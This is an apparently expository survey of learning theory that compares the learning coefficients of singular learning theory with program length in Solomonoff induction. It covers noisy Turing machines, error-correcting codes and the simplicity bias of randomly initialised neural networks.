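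The standard Solomonoff argument applies to programs. Bushnaq gives equal prior probability to all programs of a fixed length. By the padding argument, the learner's expected total log loss exceeds that of the true label probabilities by at most the length of the shortest program that computes them. Limiting the running time and memory makes the learner computable. The guarantee then covers any program that fits within these limits, even if its predictions are imperfect. Switching to another universal machine adds the length of an interpreter to the bound, multiplies the memory by a constant and raises the running time from t to the order of t log t.

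For networks, Bushnaq replaces the share of programs with a share of parameters. Choose any reference parameter w* and tolerance ε. Let C(w*, ε) be −log₂ of the prior mass of all parameters whose base-2 log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε, for both labels and on every possible input. For n data points,

expected total loss ≤ expected total loss of w* + nε + C(w*, ε),

with all terms in bits. Each parameter in this set gives the observed labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them. The evidence is therefore at least that probability multiplied by 2^(−nε) and by the set's prior mass. Taking the expected negative logarithm gives the bound, without any assumption about the inputs. Excluding inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, can enlarge the set and tighten the bound.

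The bound limits the total loss, so it does not guarantee good predictions immediately after a change of setting. If w* works both indoors and outdoors and C(w*, ε) is 2,000 bits, the learner could still guess at chance on nearly 2,000 indoor images, losing one bit on each. The bound also requires the learner to keep learning from the indoor labels, which a network with frozen weights does not do.

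Bushnaq asks whether C(w*, ε) grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for small ε, with some λ′ analogous to the learning coefficient λ. The two can differ, even in a model with one weight. Let the weight w and the input x lie between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior on w, and let the log odds of label 1 be wx. The reference w* = 0 gives both labels a probability of 1/2. For small ε, a weight matches it closely enough on every input if |w| is at most about 1.39ε, so λ′ = 1. The average divergence is proportional to w², so λ = 1/2. With 10,000 data points and the best choice of ε, Bushnaq's bound on the excess loss is 13.7 bits. The Clarke–Barron formula gives 3.8 bits if the inputs are uniformly random and w* gives the true label probabilities.

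The exponent doubles because a small change in w changes each log-probability by an amount proportional to the size of the change in w. When w* gives the true probabilities, these changes cancel on average and leave only a quadratic effect. The same bound then holds under the weaker condition that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ε on every input, which restores the exponent 1/2.

Bushnaq expects C(w*, ε) to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε) in practice, but when w* gives the true probabilities, it must be at least as large, with ε in the same units. A parameter that matches w* to within ε on every input also has an average divergence of at most ε, but the converse does not hold, so the set of parameters that determines C(w*, ε) is the smaller one. Bushnaq leaves open whether the sampling methods used for the LLC could estimate C(w*, ε) in real networks.

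### Translating between networks and programs

Two programming languages are equivalent in Solomonoff induction because each can interpret the other with a program of fixed length. Bushnaq asks whether the same is true of a neural network and a universal machine with limited time and memory, and states two conjectures, one for each direction.

The first conjecture is that a learner that averages over programs does as well as any network parameter w*, up to the sum of C(w*, ε), the length of a description of the architecture, and some terms for numerical precision. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network. For models that meet their conditions, Troiani and Murfet's inequality between M and the evidence is a version of this conjecture without limits on time and memory.

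The second conjecture is that a learner averaging over network parameters does as well as any program μ*, up to the program's length, a term for implementing the universal machine in the network, and a term nε. Bushnaq thinks this is false for many architectures. He defines a network as any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials of a fixed degree. There is little reason to expect a uniform prior over a polynomial's coefficients to behave like a uniform prior over programs.

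A more plausible version covers only architectures that can simulate a universal machine, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove the conjecture for such transformers and found that unused weights are less free than unused program bits. In the discussion of *From SLT to AIT*, he considers storing each program bit in one ReLU neuron. A shorter program leaves some neurons unused, and a very negative bias can keep their output at zero. Their other weights can then vary widely, but the bias cannot, and the weights must stay small enough not to overcome it. These restrictions leave a factor above 1 in front of the program length.

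The penalty could be large. Suppose a network has room for 10,000 program bits, and silencing an unused neuron confines its parameters to half of their prior volume. Each unused neuron then adds a penalty of one bit. A 100-bit program would leave 9,900 neurons unused, and the resulting 9,900-bit penalty would cancel almost all the advantage of a short program.

Murfet raised a more general objection to an earlier sketch of Bushnaq's argument, which Bushnaq has since replaced. If weights have finite precision, there are only countably many settings, and the total prediction error is at most the negative logarithm of the prior probability of the true setting. This bound holds for any prior, so in Murfet's view program length enters only if someone builds it into the prior. If weights are continuous, the leading term is λ log n, and the prior normally affects only the bounded term. Murfet therefore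 attributes the central place of program length in Solomonoff's theory to its countable set of hypotheses.

Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over the weights of a recurrent network could favour short programs by itself, because each unneeded program bit would free some weights. Both then described the likely result as an inequality, in which the program's length would give an upper bound on λ. A network can compute a function by simulating a program, but it may have a more degenerate way to compute the same function. Murfet's point about leading terms also depends on the sizes of C, λ and n. For C = 10,000 bits and λ = 100, the constant C is about five times as large as λ log₂ n at a million data points.

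Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, translate every program that runs within given limits on time and memory into the weights of a transformer. They give the weights for a program of length ℓ a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ), and all other weights a probability of zero. As the limits grow, the shortest two-part code under this prior comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can achieve. Transformers can express the necessary programs, but in this construction the preference for short ones comes entirely from the chosen prior.

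In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) finds a link that does not require a specially designed prior. It applies to transformers that repeat the same layer and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. For functions of high complexity C, the smallest weight norm of any such network that computes the function, measured in suitable units, approaches C/log₂ C. The logarithm appears because the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information, about log₂ C bits for each weight. This theorem concerns only the network with the smallest norm for each function, whereas the second conjecture concerns the total prior mass of all networks that compute it. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that common priors such as the Gaussian are unlikely to reproduce Solomonoff's preference among functions.

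Even a proof of the second conjecture would describe Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a dialogue by Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, one participant illustrates the difference with the parity problem, in which the label indicates whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. The rule has a short description, and linear algebra can recover it from examples, but gradient descent from a generic starting point does not find it efficiently when the subset is large.

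## Whether degenerate solutions are short programs

Comparing program length with the learning coefficient directly requires a model whose parameters are programs. Researchers have built such a model from Turing machines by making every instruction slightly unreliable. In this model, short programs have low learning coefficients, but a longer program can have an even lower coefficient if it allows error correction.

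### Turing machines with noisy code

At each step, a Turing machine reads one symbol from a tape. That symbol and the machine's current state determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters next, and whether it moves left, moves right or stays. The machine's code is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state. Such codes are discrete, so there is no volume around them to measure.

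*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) replaces each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries. A universal machine runs this noisy code for a fixed number of steps, drawing a fresh sample each time it reads an entry. The output is the final state, whose probability is a polynomial in the parameters. Ordinary programs are the corners of the parameter space, where each entry has one value with probability 1. With N symbols and M states, each of the NM rows has N + M free parameters, so d = NM(N + M).

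Suppose some program solves the task using only N′ of the symbols and M′ of the states. The rows for unused symbols and states never come into play, so their parameters can take any values. Each remaining parameter adds at most ½ to the learning coefficient, which gives the theorem of Clift and colleagues:

λ ≤ ½(N + M)N′M′.

For example, ten symbols and ten states give 2,000 parameters, so d/2 is 1,000. If a program with three symbols and two states solves the task, λ is at most 60. The unused rows play the same role as the unused bits in Bushnaq's padding argument.

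The theorem implies that the coefficient is low when a short program exists, but the converse does not follow. Clift and colleagues point out that λ also depends on how a program uses its symbols and states.

### Read errors and curvature

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, work out this dependence for programs that answer every input correctly. Let wᵢ be the probability of one particular misreading, such as reading "left" instead of "right" in a certain row. The program itself is the point w = 0. An error syndrome is a list of the misreadings that occur in one run. The influence function gᵢ(x) counts the syndromes with exactly one error, of type i, that make the output wrong on input x. For small w, the probability of a wrong output is therefore

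P(x, w) ≈ Σ gᵢ(x)wᵢ.

If the correct answers were completely free of noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence would be roughly proportional to P. Murfet and Troiani instead mix a small share μ of fair coin tosses into both the true answers and the predictions. Near the program, the excess loss K then lies between two constant multiples of

H(w) = E[P(x, w)²],

where E is the average over inputs. K and H therefore have the same learning coefficient. Inserting the approximation for P gives the second derivatives at the program:

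∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)].

A direction in parameter space has no curvature if the effects of its errors cancel on every input. The number of curved directions is the number of linearly independent influence functions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate rows, an error in one set of rows cannot affect the other kind of input, so the mixed second derivatives between the two sets are zero. Higher derivatives depend in the same way on syndromes with several errors.

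### The detectA machine

The detectA task is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. A machine with three symbols (A, B and blank) and two states (accept and reject) has 30 parameters. In one natural solution, the machine starts in the reject state, moves right past each B, and switches permanently to accept when it reads an A. Murfet and Troiani calculate this machine's influence functions by hand for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters.

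Of the 30 types of error, 24 never change the output when they occur alone. For example, the machine never normally reads a B in the accept state, so a single error in the instruction for that case is harmless. The other six types can change the output. If the machine wrongly switches to accept on reading a B, the influence on the string BB is 2, because two of the eight possible single errors of this type lead to acceptance. Three of the six types affect the output only on the string BA, with influences of 1, 2 and 1. Their influence functions are proportional to one another, so only four of the six functions are linearly independent, and H is curved in 4 of the 30 directions.

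Part of this degeneracy arises because there are only six test strings, so no program could have more than six curved directions. Two of the flat directions also lead out of the parameter space, because following them would require a negative error probability. Within the space, all six critical probabilities must be below about √ε to keep H below ε, so all six limit the volume.

Clift and colleagues had found a 14-dimensional set of exact solutions to the same task, which implies λ ≤ (30 − 14)/2 = 8, whereas a regular model would have λ = 15. Their sampling estimates of λ, for strings of up to seven to ten letters, ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 3.5. They describe the estimates as rough, so the results support a coefficient well below 15 but not a precise value.

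Their sampler also found a different machine for detectA. Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines for one type of error, failing to switch to accept on reading an A. Both machines have the same influence function and curvature for this error. Different programs for the same task can therefore have the same curvature in some directions, even though their full geometries may differ.

### The error-correction bound

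Suppose a program still gives the right output after any l or fewer read errors. A wrong output then requires at least l + 1 errors, so every term of P contains at least l + 1 factors wᵢ, and every term of H contains at least 2(l + 1). If each wᵢ is below a small multiple of ε^(1/(2l+2)), H is below ε. These parameters fill a cube with a volume of order ε^(d/(2l+2)), which gives

λ ≤ d/(2(l + 1)).

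Without error correction, this is the usual limit of d/2. A program that corrects one error has at most half that coefficient.

No program in this model can correct every single error, because if the universal machine misreads the final state, no step remains to repair the output. Murfet and Troiani therefore apply the bound to a face of the parameter space on which only selected errors can occur, and d counts only those errors. For detectA, the 24 errors that the program can correct individually define such a face, so the restricted coefficient is at most 24/4 = 6.

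This bound applies when the six critical entries are perfectly reliable, but the same volume argument extends to the full space. H stays below ε if the six critical probabilities are below a multiple of √ε and the other 24 are below a multiple of ε^(1/4). The exponents add up to 6/2 + 24/4 = 9, so λ ≤ 9 for these six strings and two steps.

### When a longer code has the lower coefficient

Error correction can matter more than program length, as a constructed example shows. Suppose a program must store four bits, which a noise-free decoder reads. Each stored bit i is misread with probability wᵢ, which has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The output is wrong if any of the four decoded bits is wrong, and the excess loss is P², where P is the probability of a wrong output.

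Without protection, P ≈ w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄. The condition P² ≤ ε limits this sum to at most δ = √ε. The allowed corner of the four-dimensional cube has volume δ⁴/24 = ε²/24, so λ = 2.

The Hamming code adds three check bits to the four data bits. The decoder can then correct any single misreading, but any two misreadings give a wrong answer. P is therefore approximately the sum of wᵢwⱼ over all 21 pairs. Up to constant factors, P ≤ δ means that the product of the two largest probabilities is at most δ.

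If all seven probabilities are at most √δ, this condition holds, which contributes a volume of δ^(7/2). Otherwise, one probability has a value a above √δ, and the other six can be at most δ/a. Any of the seven can be the large one, so this case contributes

7 ∫ (δ/a)⁶ da = (7/5)(δ^(7/2) − δ⁶),

with a running from √δ to 1. The total is (12/5)δ^(7/2) − (7/5)δ⁶. Its leading term is proportional to ε^(7/4), so λ = 7/4. The seven-bit code has a lower coefficient than the four-bit code and gains on it by a factor of n^(1/4) in the posterior.

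Redundancy does not always pay. A single unprotected bit has λ = 1/2. With three copies and a majority vote, the same calculation gives a volume of

δ^(3/2) + 3 ∫ (δ/a)² da = 4δ^(3/2) − 3δ²,

so λ = 3/4. In a Hamming code, each stored bit adds 1/4 instead of 1/2, so the code has to be less than twice as long as the data to lower λ. Three copies of one bit form the smallest Hamming code.

| Data bits | λ without protection | Length of Hamming code | λ with protection |
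|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 7/4 |
| 11 | 11/2 | 15 | 15/4 |

The advantage of the seven-bit code is small in practice. With a million data points, n^(1/4) is about 32, but because of constant factors in the volumes, the seven-bit code has only about five times the prior mass of the four-bit code at ε = 10⁻⁶. Murfet and Troiani also expect the lower-order terms of the free energy to matter for programs.

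A real decoder would also be part of the program, and its own entries would be unreliable too. One unprotected parameter can add ½ to λ, while the seven-bit code saves only ¼. The code would keep its advantage only if the decoder were well protected or decoded many blocks of data.

These values of λ also depend on the small amount of noise in the answers, because the loss is proportional to P² only when P is well below μ. If μ is so small that the data contain hardly any noisy answers, the loss is closer to P over the relevant range. The effective exponents are then 4 for the four-bit code and 7/2 for the seven-bit code, so the longer code still has the advantage.

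### "Simple versus Short" and the replies

Murfet's note *Simple versus Short* gave an earlier version of the argument, which covered a single entry with two possible values. If the program tolerates s misreadings of that entry, its coefficient is at most 1/(s + 2), compared with ½ if it tolerates none. The later bound tightens this to 1/(2s + 2). For one tolerated misreading, the bound falls from 1/3 to 1/4.

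The note also points out that a program can correct errors by running several times and taking a majority vote. This takes more time but doesn't require extra copies of the data, because each reading is a fresh sample. If a program reads one entry three times and the vote is free of errors, P is about 3w² and λ is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for an unprotected bit and 3/4 for three separate copies.

Murfet concluded that simplicity, in the sense of a low λ, includes robustness to errors. One commenter objected that Bayesian statistics with typical models is well understood to favour short descriptions, with caveats for neural networks. Murfet replied that this link holds for regular models, which do not include neural networks. Murfet also conceded that noisy Turing machines may not be typical, so it is unclear how far the example generalises.

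According to the note, nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction. Murfet suggests a possible example: "backup heads", which are attention heads in a transformer that take over when researchers disable another head. A commenter mentioned a third-hand report of transformer layers that reduce their output when the same information is already in their input. Murfet also speculates that a reinforcement learning agent with effective control of its environment could correct errors through its actions, which would let it use a simpler policy.

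The note's argument concerns errors in a program's code and which programs have high probability under the Bayesian posterior. It does not establish that training selects programs that are robust to errors in their inputs, which is how another reader interpreted it. Backup heads would be better evidence if researchers could show that these heads lower the local learning coefficient and that training tends to produce them for this reason.

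### Complexity and robustness in one formula

In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, the economist Jin (2026) proves a more general relation between complexity and robustness. Jin studies a Bayesian agent for whom several explanations fit the data equally well. A "narrative" is a connected set of best parameters that share one local learning coefficient. Near each of its points, the narrative is the solution set of r independent equations φ₁(w) = 0, …, φᵣ(w) = 0, and Jin calls r its complexity.

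Each equation also has a robustness ρⱼ, which says how loosely it can hold without spoiling the fit. If K is comparable to the sum of |φⱼ|^(2ρⱼ), then

λ = ½(1/ρ₁ + … + 1/ρᵣ).

To keep K below ε, each |φⱼ| must be below about ε^(1/(2ρⱼ)), and multiplying these widths gives the exponent. If the sum bounds K only from above, up to a constant, the formula gives an upper bound on λ, and if it bounds K only from below, a lower bound.

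In Jin's main example, a worker tries to explain poor results by ability a and circumstances b, both between 0 and 1. The excess loss is

K = ½a²[(b − s)^(2k) + (a − b)^(2k)],

where s is a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. The worker can blame a lack of ability, a = 0. This explanation needs one equation with robustness 1, so λ = 1/2. Alternatively, ability and circumstances can both equal s. This needs two equations, each with robustness k, so λ = 1/k. With k = 1, the posterior favours the explanation with one equation. With k = 2, the coefficients are equal. From k = 3 onwards, the posterior favours the more complex explanation because it tolerates larger deviations.

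The error-correction bound has the same form. A program that corrects l errors turns each requirement wᵢ = 0 into an equation with robustness of at least l + 1. For the Hamming code, this gives λ ≤ 7/4. Jin's main theorem does not give a matching lower bound, because a single bit can be wrong with any probability without affecting the output. A supplement extends the theorem to cases where the fit worsens only if several equations fail together. Because a single wrong bit is harmless, exact solutions extend from the error-free code along seven axes. Elsewhere on each axis, one bit is sometimes wrong. When it is, the decoder cannot correct a second error, so the other six bits are unprotected and the local coefficient is 3, which is higher than at the error-free code.

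Jin's complexity measure counts equations in parameter space, not program instructions. The theorem therefore explains why robustness can outweigh the number of constraints, but it does not show that λ measures program length.

### Dependence on the machine, the noise and the time limit

Murfet and Troiani know of no counterpart to the invariance theorem for the geometry of noisy programs, and doubt that each program has one natural geometry. A change in λ also matters more than that theorem's constant number of bits, because λ multiplies log n in the free energy.

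Clift and colleagues give the example of a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up its result in a built-in table. The internal structure of that part has no effect on the geometry, because the machine never executes it. They also suggest that adding subroutines to the universal machine, which changes the learning coefficients, might make programs easier to find by sampling or gradient descent.

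The coefficient also depends on how noise enters the computation. If the universal machine sampled each entry once per run and reused the result, a majority vote over three readings would correct nothing, because all three would contain the same error. The coefficient of the entry in the earlier example would then rise from 1/4 back to 1/2 with the same program.

The time limit can affect λ even if all the correct programs halt well before it, because a read error can send a program into a computation that does not halt. The output then depends on when the universal machine stops. Murfet and Troiani acknowledge the fixed number of steps as a limitation.

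Jin proves that the local learning coefficient is the same for every smooth, positive prior and does not change under analytic, invertible changes of coordinates. Switching to another universal machine can change the output distribution at each parameter, so it is more than a change of coordinates.

### What carries over to neural networks

The formula for the second derivatives has a direct counterpart in networks. If a network has Gaussian output noise and reproduces the true function, the second derivatives of K are proportional to averages of products of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. K has no curvature in a direction if moving the weights that way leaves the output unchanged, to first order, on every input. In the Turing machine model, these derivatives also count particular read errors. Murfet and Troiani do not expect such a precise link in a generic continuous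 version of a program, although unused code would often still produce degeneracy.

The error-correction results carry over less directly to neural networks. Changing a network weight affects every use of that weight, whereas the noisy Turing machine draws a new sample each time it reads. Running the same altered weights several times and taking a vote would therefore give no protection. Separate components that can replace one another might give some, but they add weights, so their effect on λ depends on how much protection they provide relative to the weights they add.

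The network with output w₁w₂x has a simple form of this protection when both weights are zero, because changing either one alone doesn't change the output. Its learning coefficient of 1/2 reflects how the weights multiply together, and neither weight is an unused part of a longer program.

Murfet and Troiani propose that the posterior can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function, a view they call structural Bayesianism. They suggest it may extend to neural networks, but their theorems cover only noisy Turing machines. In a network, a low coefficient could come from unused weights, as in a short program, or from weights that compensate for one another's errors, and the coefficient alone does not show which.

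## Which functions random parameters produce

When we draw a network's parameters at random from the prior, the network computes a function f with probability P(f), the total prior mass of the parameters that compute f. Researchers can estimate P(f) for small networks by drawing parameters many times and counting how often each function appears. This directly tests whether simple functions have more prior mass, although the answer depends on the network and on the measure of simplicity.

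### The coding theorem and a weaker bound

Let P(x) be the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses, as in Solomonoff's theory, prints the string x and halts. The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−C(x)), and Leonid Levin's coding theorem adds an upper bound:

2^(−C(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−C(x) + constant).

All the longer programs for x therefore raise its probability by at most a constant factor.

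Most networks are not universal machines, and only the upper bound carries over to them. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derive it for any computable map with finitely many inputs. A program that contains the map can compute P(x) by running through all the inputs, so the earlier two-part bound on C(x) applies. Solving it for the probability gives

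P(x) ≤ 2^(−C(x) + C(map) + constant),

where C(map) is the length of a description of the map and its set of inputs. An output can thus be probable only if it is simple or if the map already contains much of the information in it.

Since C(x) is uncomputable, Dingle and colleagues replace it with a compression-based estimate C̃(x) and propose

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aC̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They estimate a by assuming that the bound falls to the average probability at the most complex output. This version is a conjecture about typical maps, because C̃(x) can be far above C(x). They expect it to hold if the map is simple and nonlinear, has many outputs and far more inputs, and rarely produces pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but look complex to a compressor.

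The bound fitted several maps well, including a model of how RNA molecules of 55 nucleotides fold. Half of all sequences in that model fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible structures. The bound failed for a map that multiplies a 32-bit input by a random matrix of 1s and −1s and keeps only the signs. This map produces some outputs far more often than others, but the frequent outputs are no simpler than the rest. The matrix contains 1,024 random bits, far more than the 32 bits in an output, so the inequality with C(map) allows any output to have a high probability.

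The bound does not imply any bias, even for a simple map. A network that computed each of 2¹²⁸ functions with probability 2^(−128) would satisfy it.

### Random networks with seven binary inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this bias in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one thresholded output. A string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, describes each function, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They drew up to ten billion parameter settings from Gaussian and uniform distributions. If all functions were equally likely, such a sample would be extremely unlikely to contain the same function twice.

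Many functions appeared repeatedly. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), a pattern known as Zipf's law, and the choice of parameter distribution made little difference. Extrapolated to all functions, the law implies that P(f) varies by 39 orders of magnitude. This is a long extrapolation, because under the same law the functions expected to appear at least once in ten billion draws hold only about a fifth of the prior mass.

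Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the functions' complexity, because Zipf's law does not specify which functions are common. To calculate their main measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, they split the 128-bit string into phrases, each the shortest that had not appeared earlier. They then multiplied the number of phrases by log₂ 128 = 7 and averaged the result over both reading directions. In a sample of 10⁸ draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and with two measures of how sensitive the function's output is to changes in the input.

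The fit is stronger evidence than the theory behind it. A program that describes the network and its prior probably takes more than 128 bits, and no 128-bit string has a complexity much above 128 bits. The inequality with C(map) is therefore probably vacuous at this size.

For larger networks, they estimated P(U), the probability that a random network gives every training image its correct label. They approximated the network by a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network. If U contains m images, −log₂ P(U) is the code length of the m labels, and a PAC-Bayes bound converts it into a limit on the error rate ε:

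−log(1 − ε) ≤ (−log P(U) + log(2m/δ))/(m − 1).

With 10,000 images sorted into two classes, the bound on a convolutional network's error was 13.4% for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 48.5% for small photographs (CIFAR-10). The trained networks had error rates of 2.3% and 32.0%. Solving the bound for P(U) gives code lengths of about 0.21 bits per label for the digits and 0.96 for the photographs. The code for the photograph labels is therefore barely shorter than the one bit per label needed for random labels, although the trained network classifies about two thirds of new photographs correctly. The bound applies to random networks that happen to fit the training data. It does not establish whether gradient descent produces functions with similar probabilities.

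### Weight scale, activation function and depth

The bias was present in all of these experiments, so they could not show what happens without it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the bias by using tanh units instead of ReLU units. Their networks had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer, and the same seven binary inputs. They drew the weights from Gaussian distributions with widths σ from 1 to 8.

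As the weight scale σ increased, the bias towards functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity weakened in tanh networks but hardly changed in ReLU networks. In tanh networks with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs often get unrelated outputs. Physicists call this regime chaotic. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number only rescales its output, apart from the effect of the bias terms, so the thresholded function stays nearly the same.

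Even the networks with σ = 8 had a strong bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were each about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But almost every draw produced a complex function, because each of the simplest functions still had a probability of only about 3 × 10^(−14), and the number of functions of complexity C̃ grows roughly like 2^C̃. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αC̃), all functions of complexity C̃ together have a probability proportional to 2^((1−α)C̃). With α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.9, functions with a complexity of 120 bits are together about 4,000 times as likely as functions with a complexity of zero.

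At σ = 1, the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat, as expected for α = 1. This also agrees with Zipf's law, because a function of complexity C̃ then has a rank of about 2^C̃.

Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with σ = 1 made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds performed poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance on any target. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error of tanh networks also rose with σ and with depth. For MNIST, they sampled random networks as well and found that a larger σ gave more complex functions, as measured by the estimated density of decision boundaries.

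Greater depth can make the prior over functions more concentrated or more uniform. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) cites a result by Alexander Mozeika, Bo Li and David Saad that infinitely deep random ReLU networks compute only constant Boolean functions. An appendix to Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), concludes that the prior becomes uniform at infinite depth for chaotic tanh networks.

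### A machine with an exact solution

Fink calculates the full distribution over functions for a machine made of Boolean functions instead of weights. The machine has k binary inputs and k nodes in every layer except the last, which has one. Each node computes a random Boolean function of the k values from the layer below. With two inputs and two layers, each constant function has a probability of 16.6%. Functions such as "a and b" have a probability of 5.3% each, and "copy a" and "a or b but not both" (XOR) have 4.1% each.

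A function's probability depends only on the number of 1s in its truth table. Suppose a new layer at the bottom of the machine sends each of the 2^k possible inputs to an independent random state of k bits. If the rest of the machine outputs 1 for w of the 2^k states, each entry in the new truth table is 1 with probability w/2^k, independently of the others. The number of 1s therefore drifts at random as the machine gets deeper, until it reaches 0 or 2^k and stays there. Reaching that point takes a number of layers proportional to 2^k.

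Before the constant functions dominate, the number of 1s is spread almost evenly from 0 to 2^k. If the spread were exactly even, a function with w ones would have probability 1/((2^k + 1)N), where N is the number of functions with w ones. This corresponds to a code that first specifies w and then specifies one of those N functions. Fink describes the change as a drift towards algorithmic probability, the distribution in Levin's theorem.

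That description is too strong, because the machine makes one of the simplest possible programs less likely than a uniform choice among all functions would. With seven inputs, "copy the first input" has 64 ones in its truth table, so its code takes 131 bits and its probability is 2^(−131), compared with 2^(−128) under a uniform choice. Fink (2026), in *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, derives the same distribution but describes the bias only by the number of ones.

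### The shortest Boolean formula

Mingard's thesis uses a measure of simplicity that is closer to the network's structure. It studies networks with one hidden layer whose input weights are −1, 0 or 1. A hidden unit switches on if every input with weight 1 is on and every input with weight −1 is off. The output is 1 if any hidden unit is on, and a coin toss determines whether the output is inverted. Each network therefore corresponds to a formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or". The complexity of a function is the number of literals (variables or negated variables) in its shortest formula of this kind.

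For four inputs, 10⁸ random draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions. The constant functions were the most common. Parity functions, which depend on whether a set of inputs contains an odd number of 1s, were much rarer than some other functions with equally long formulas.

We can see the reason in a network with seven inputs and 64 hidden units, the fewest that can express every function. A random unit switches on for a given input with probability (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. The chance that none of the 64 units switches on for that input is about 2%, so most random networks compute a constant function with some exceptions. A specific function with a single exception has a probability between about 10^(−4) and 10^(−2), although its formula needs seven literals.

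"Copy the first input" needs only one literal. But apart from rare units with no connections, every hidden unit must require the first input to be on or, if the output is inverted, every unit must require it to be off. Each unit does so with probability 1/3, so the function's probability is at most about 2^(−101), or 4 × 10^(−31). Doubling the number of hidden units roughly squares this probability. Bushnaq found a similar problem when trying to store programs in ReLU networks, where unneeded units also had to satisfy conditions.

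According to the thesis, for parity on k of n inputs, −log P(f) grows in proportion to k2^(n−1), while the shortest formula has k2^(k−1) literals. Adding irrelevant inputs, and the hidden units the network then needs to stay fully expressive, therefore makes the function far less likely without lengthening its formula.

Weight decay, which penalises nonzero weights, favours short formulas more directly, because the smallest number of nonzero input weights needed to compute a function equals the length of its shortest formula. Mingard approximates the effect of weight decay as an extra factor in the posterior that falls exponentially with formula length. This assumes that the smallest network for each function contributes more to the posterior than the many larger ones.

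### Simple functions with little prior mass

The following table compares measures for four seven-input functions that all have short programs. The last column is −log₂ P(f) in Fink's machine if every number of ones is equally likely.

| Function | Literals in shortest formula | Lempel–Ziv complexity | −log₂ P(f) in Fink's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 only if all inputs are 1 | 7 | 17.5 | 14 |
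| Copy the first input | 1 | 21 | 131 |
| Parity of all inputs | 448 | 91 | 131 |

A correlation between P(f) and one of these measures therefore does not establish a bias toward short programs. The Lempel–Ziv values also depend on the order in which the inputs are listed. In a scrambled order, "copy the first input" would have almost the same Lempel–Ziv complexity as a random string. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem in principle, but for strings of 128 bits it depends too much on the choice of universal machine to determine whether there is such a bias.

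The upper bound allows simple functions to have low probability, and computable maps typically produce such functions. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains why these functions can be numerous and still have little total probability. Suppose the inputs are strings of N bits and P(x) = 2^(−C(x)−Δ), so that x lies Δ bits below the bound. Then 2^(N−C(x)−Δ) inputs produce x. If the map is simple, one can specify any of these inputs in about N − Δ bits by describing x and giving the input's position in the list of inputs that produce x. Only a fraction of about 2^(−Δ) of all N-bit strings have descriptions this short, so the outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ).

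A random draw will thus rarely produce such a function, but a real task may require one. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) points out that this weakens a common explanation of why networks generalise, which is that natural functions and the network's preferred functions are both simple. The natural functions must also be among the simple ones that the network favours.

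### Prior probability and the learning coefficient

Both P(f) and the learning coefficient λ describe volumes of parameters, but they contribute different terms to the free energy. When a network outputs definite labels and the data contain no errors, a parameter has likelihood 1 if it fits all the labels and 0 otherwise, so the evidence is the prior mass of the parameters that fit the data. With seven binary inputs, the evidence falls until the data include all 128 input combinations. After that, only the true function f fits, so the evidence stays at P(f) and the complexity penalty stays at −log P(f), however many more data points arrive.

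The volume law gives the same result if the error rate replaces the excess loss. If all inputs are equally likely, every function other than f has an error rate of at least 1/128, so for any smaller tolerance ε, the volume V(ε) is exactly P(f). The exponent of ε is therefore 0 for every function with positive prior mass, and the functions differ only in the constant factor P(f).

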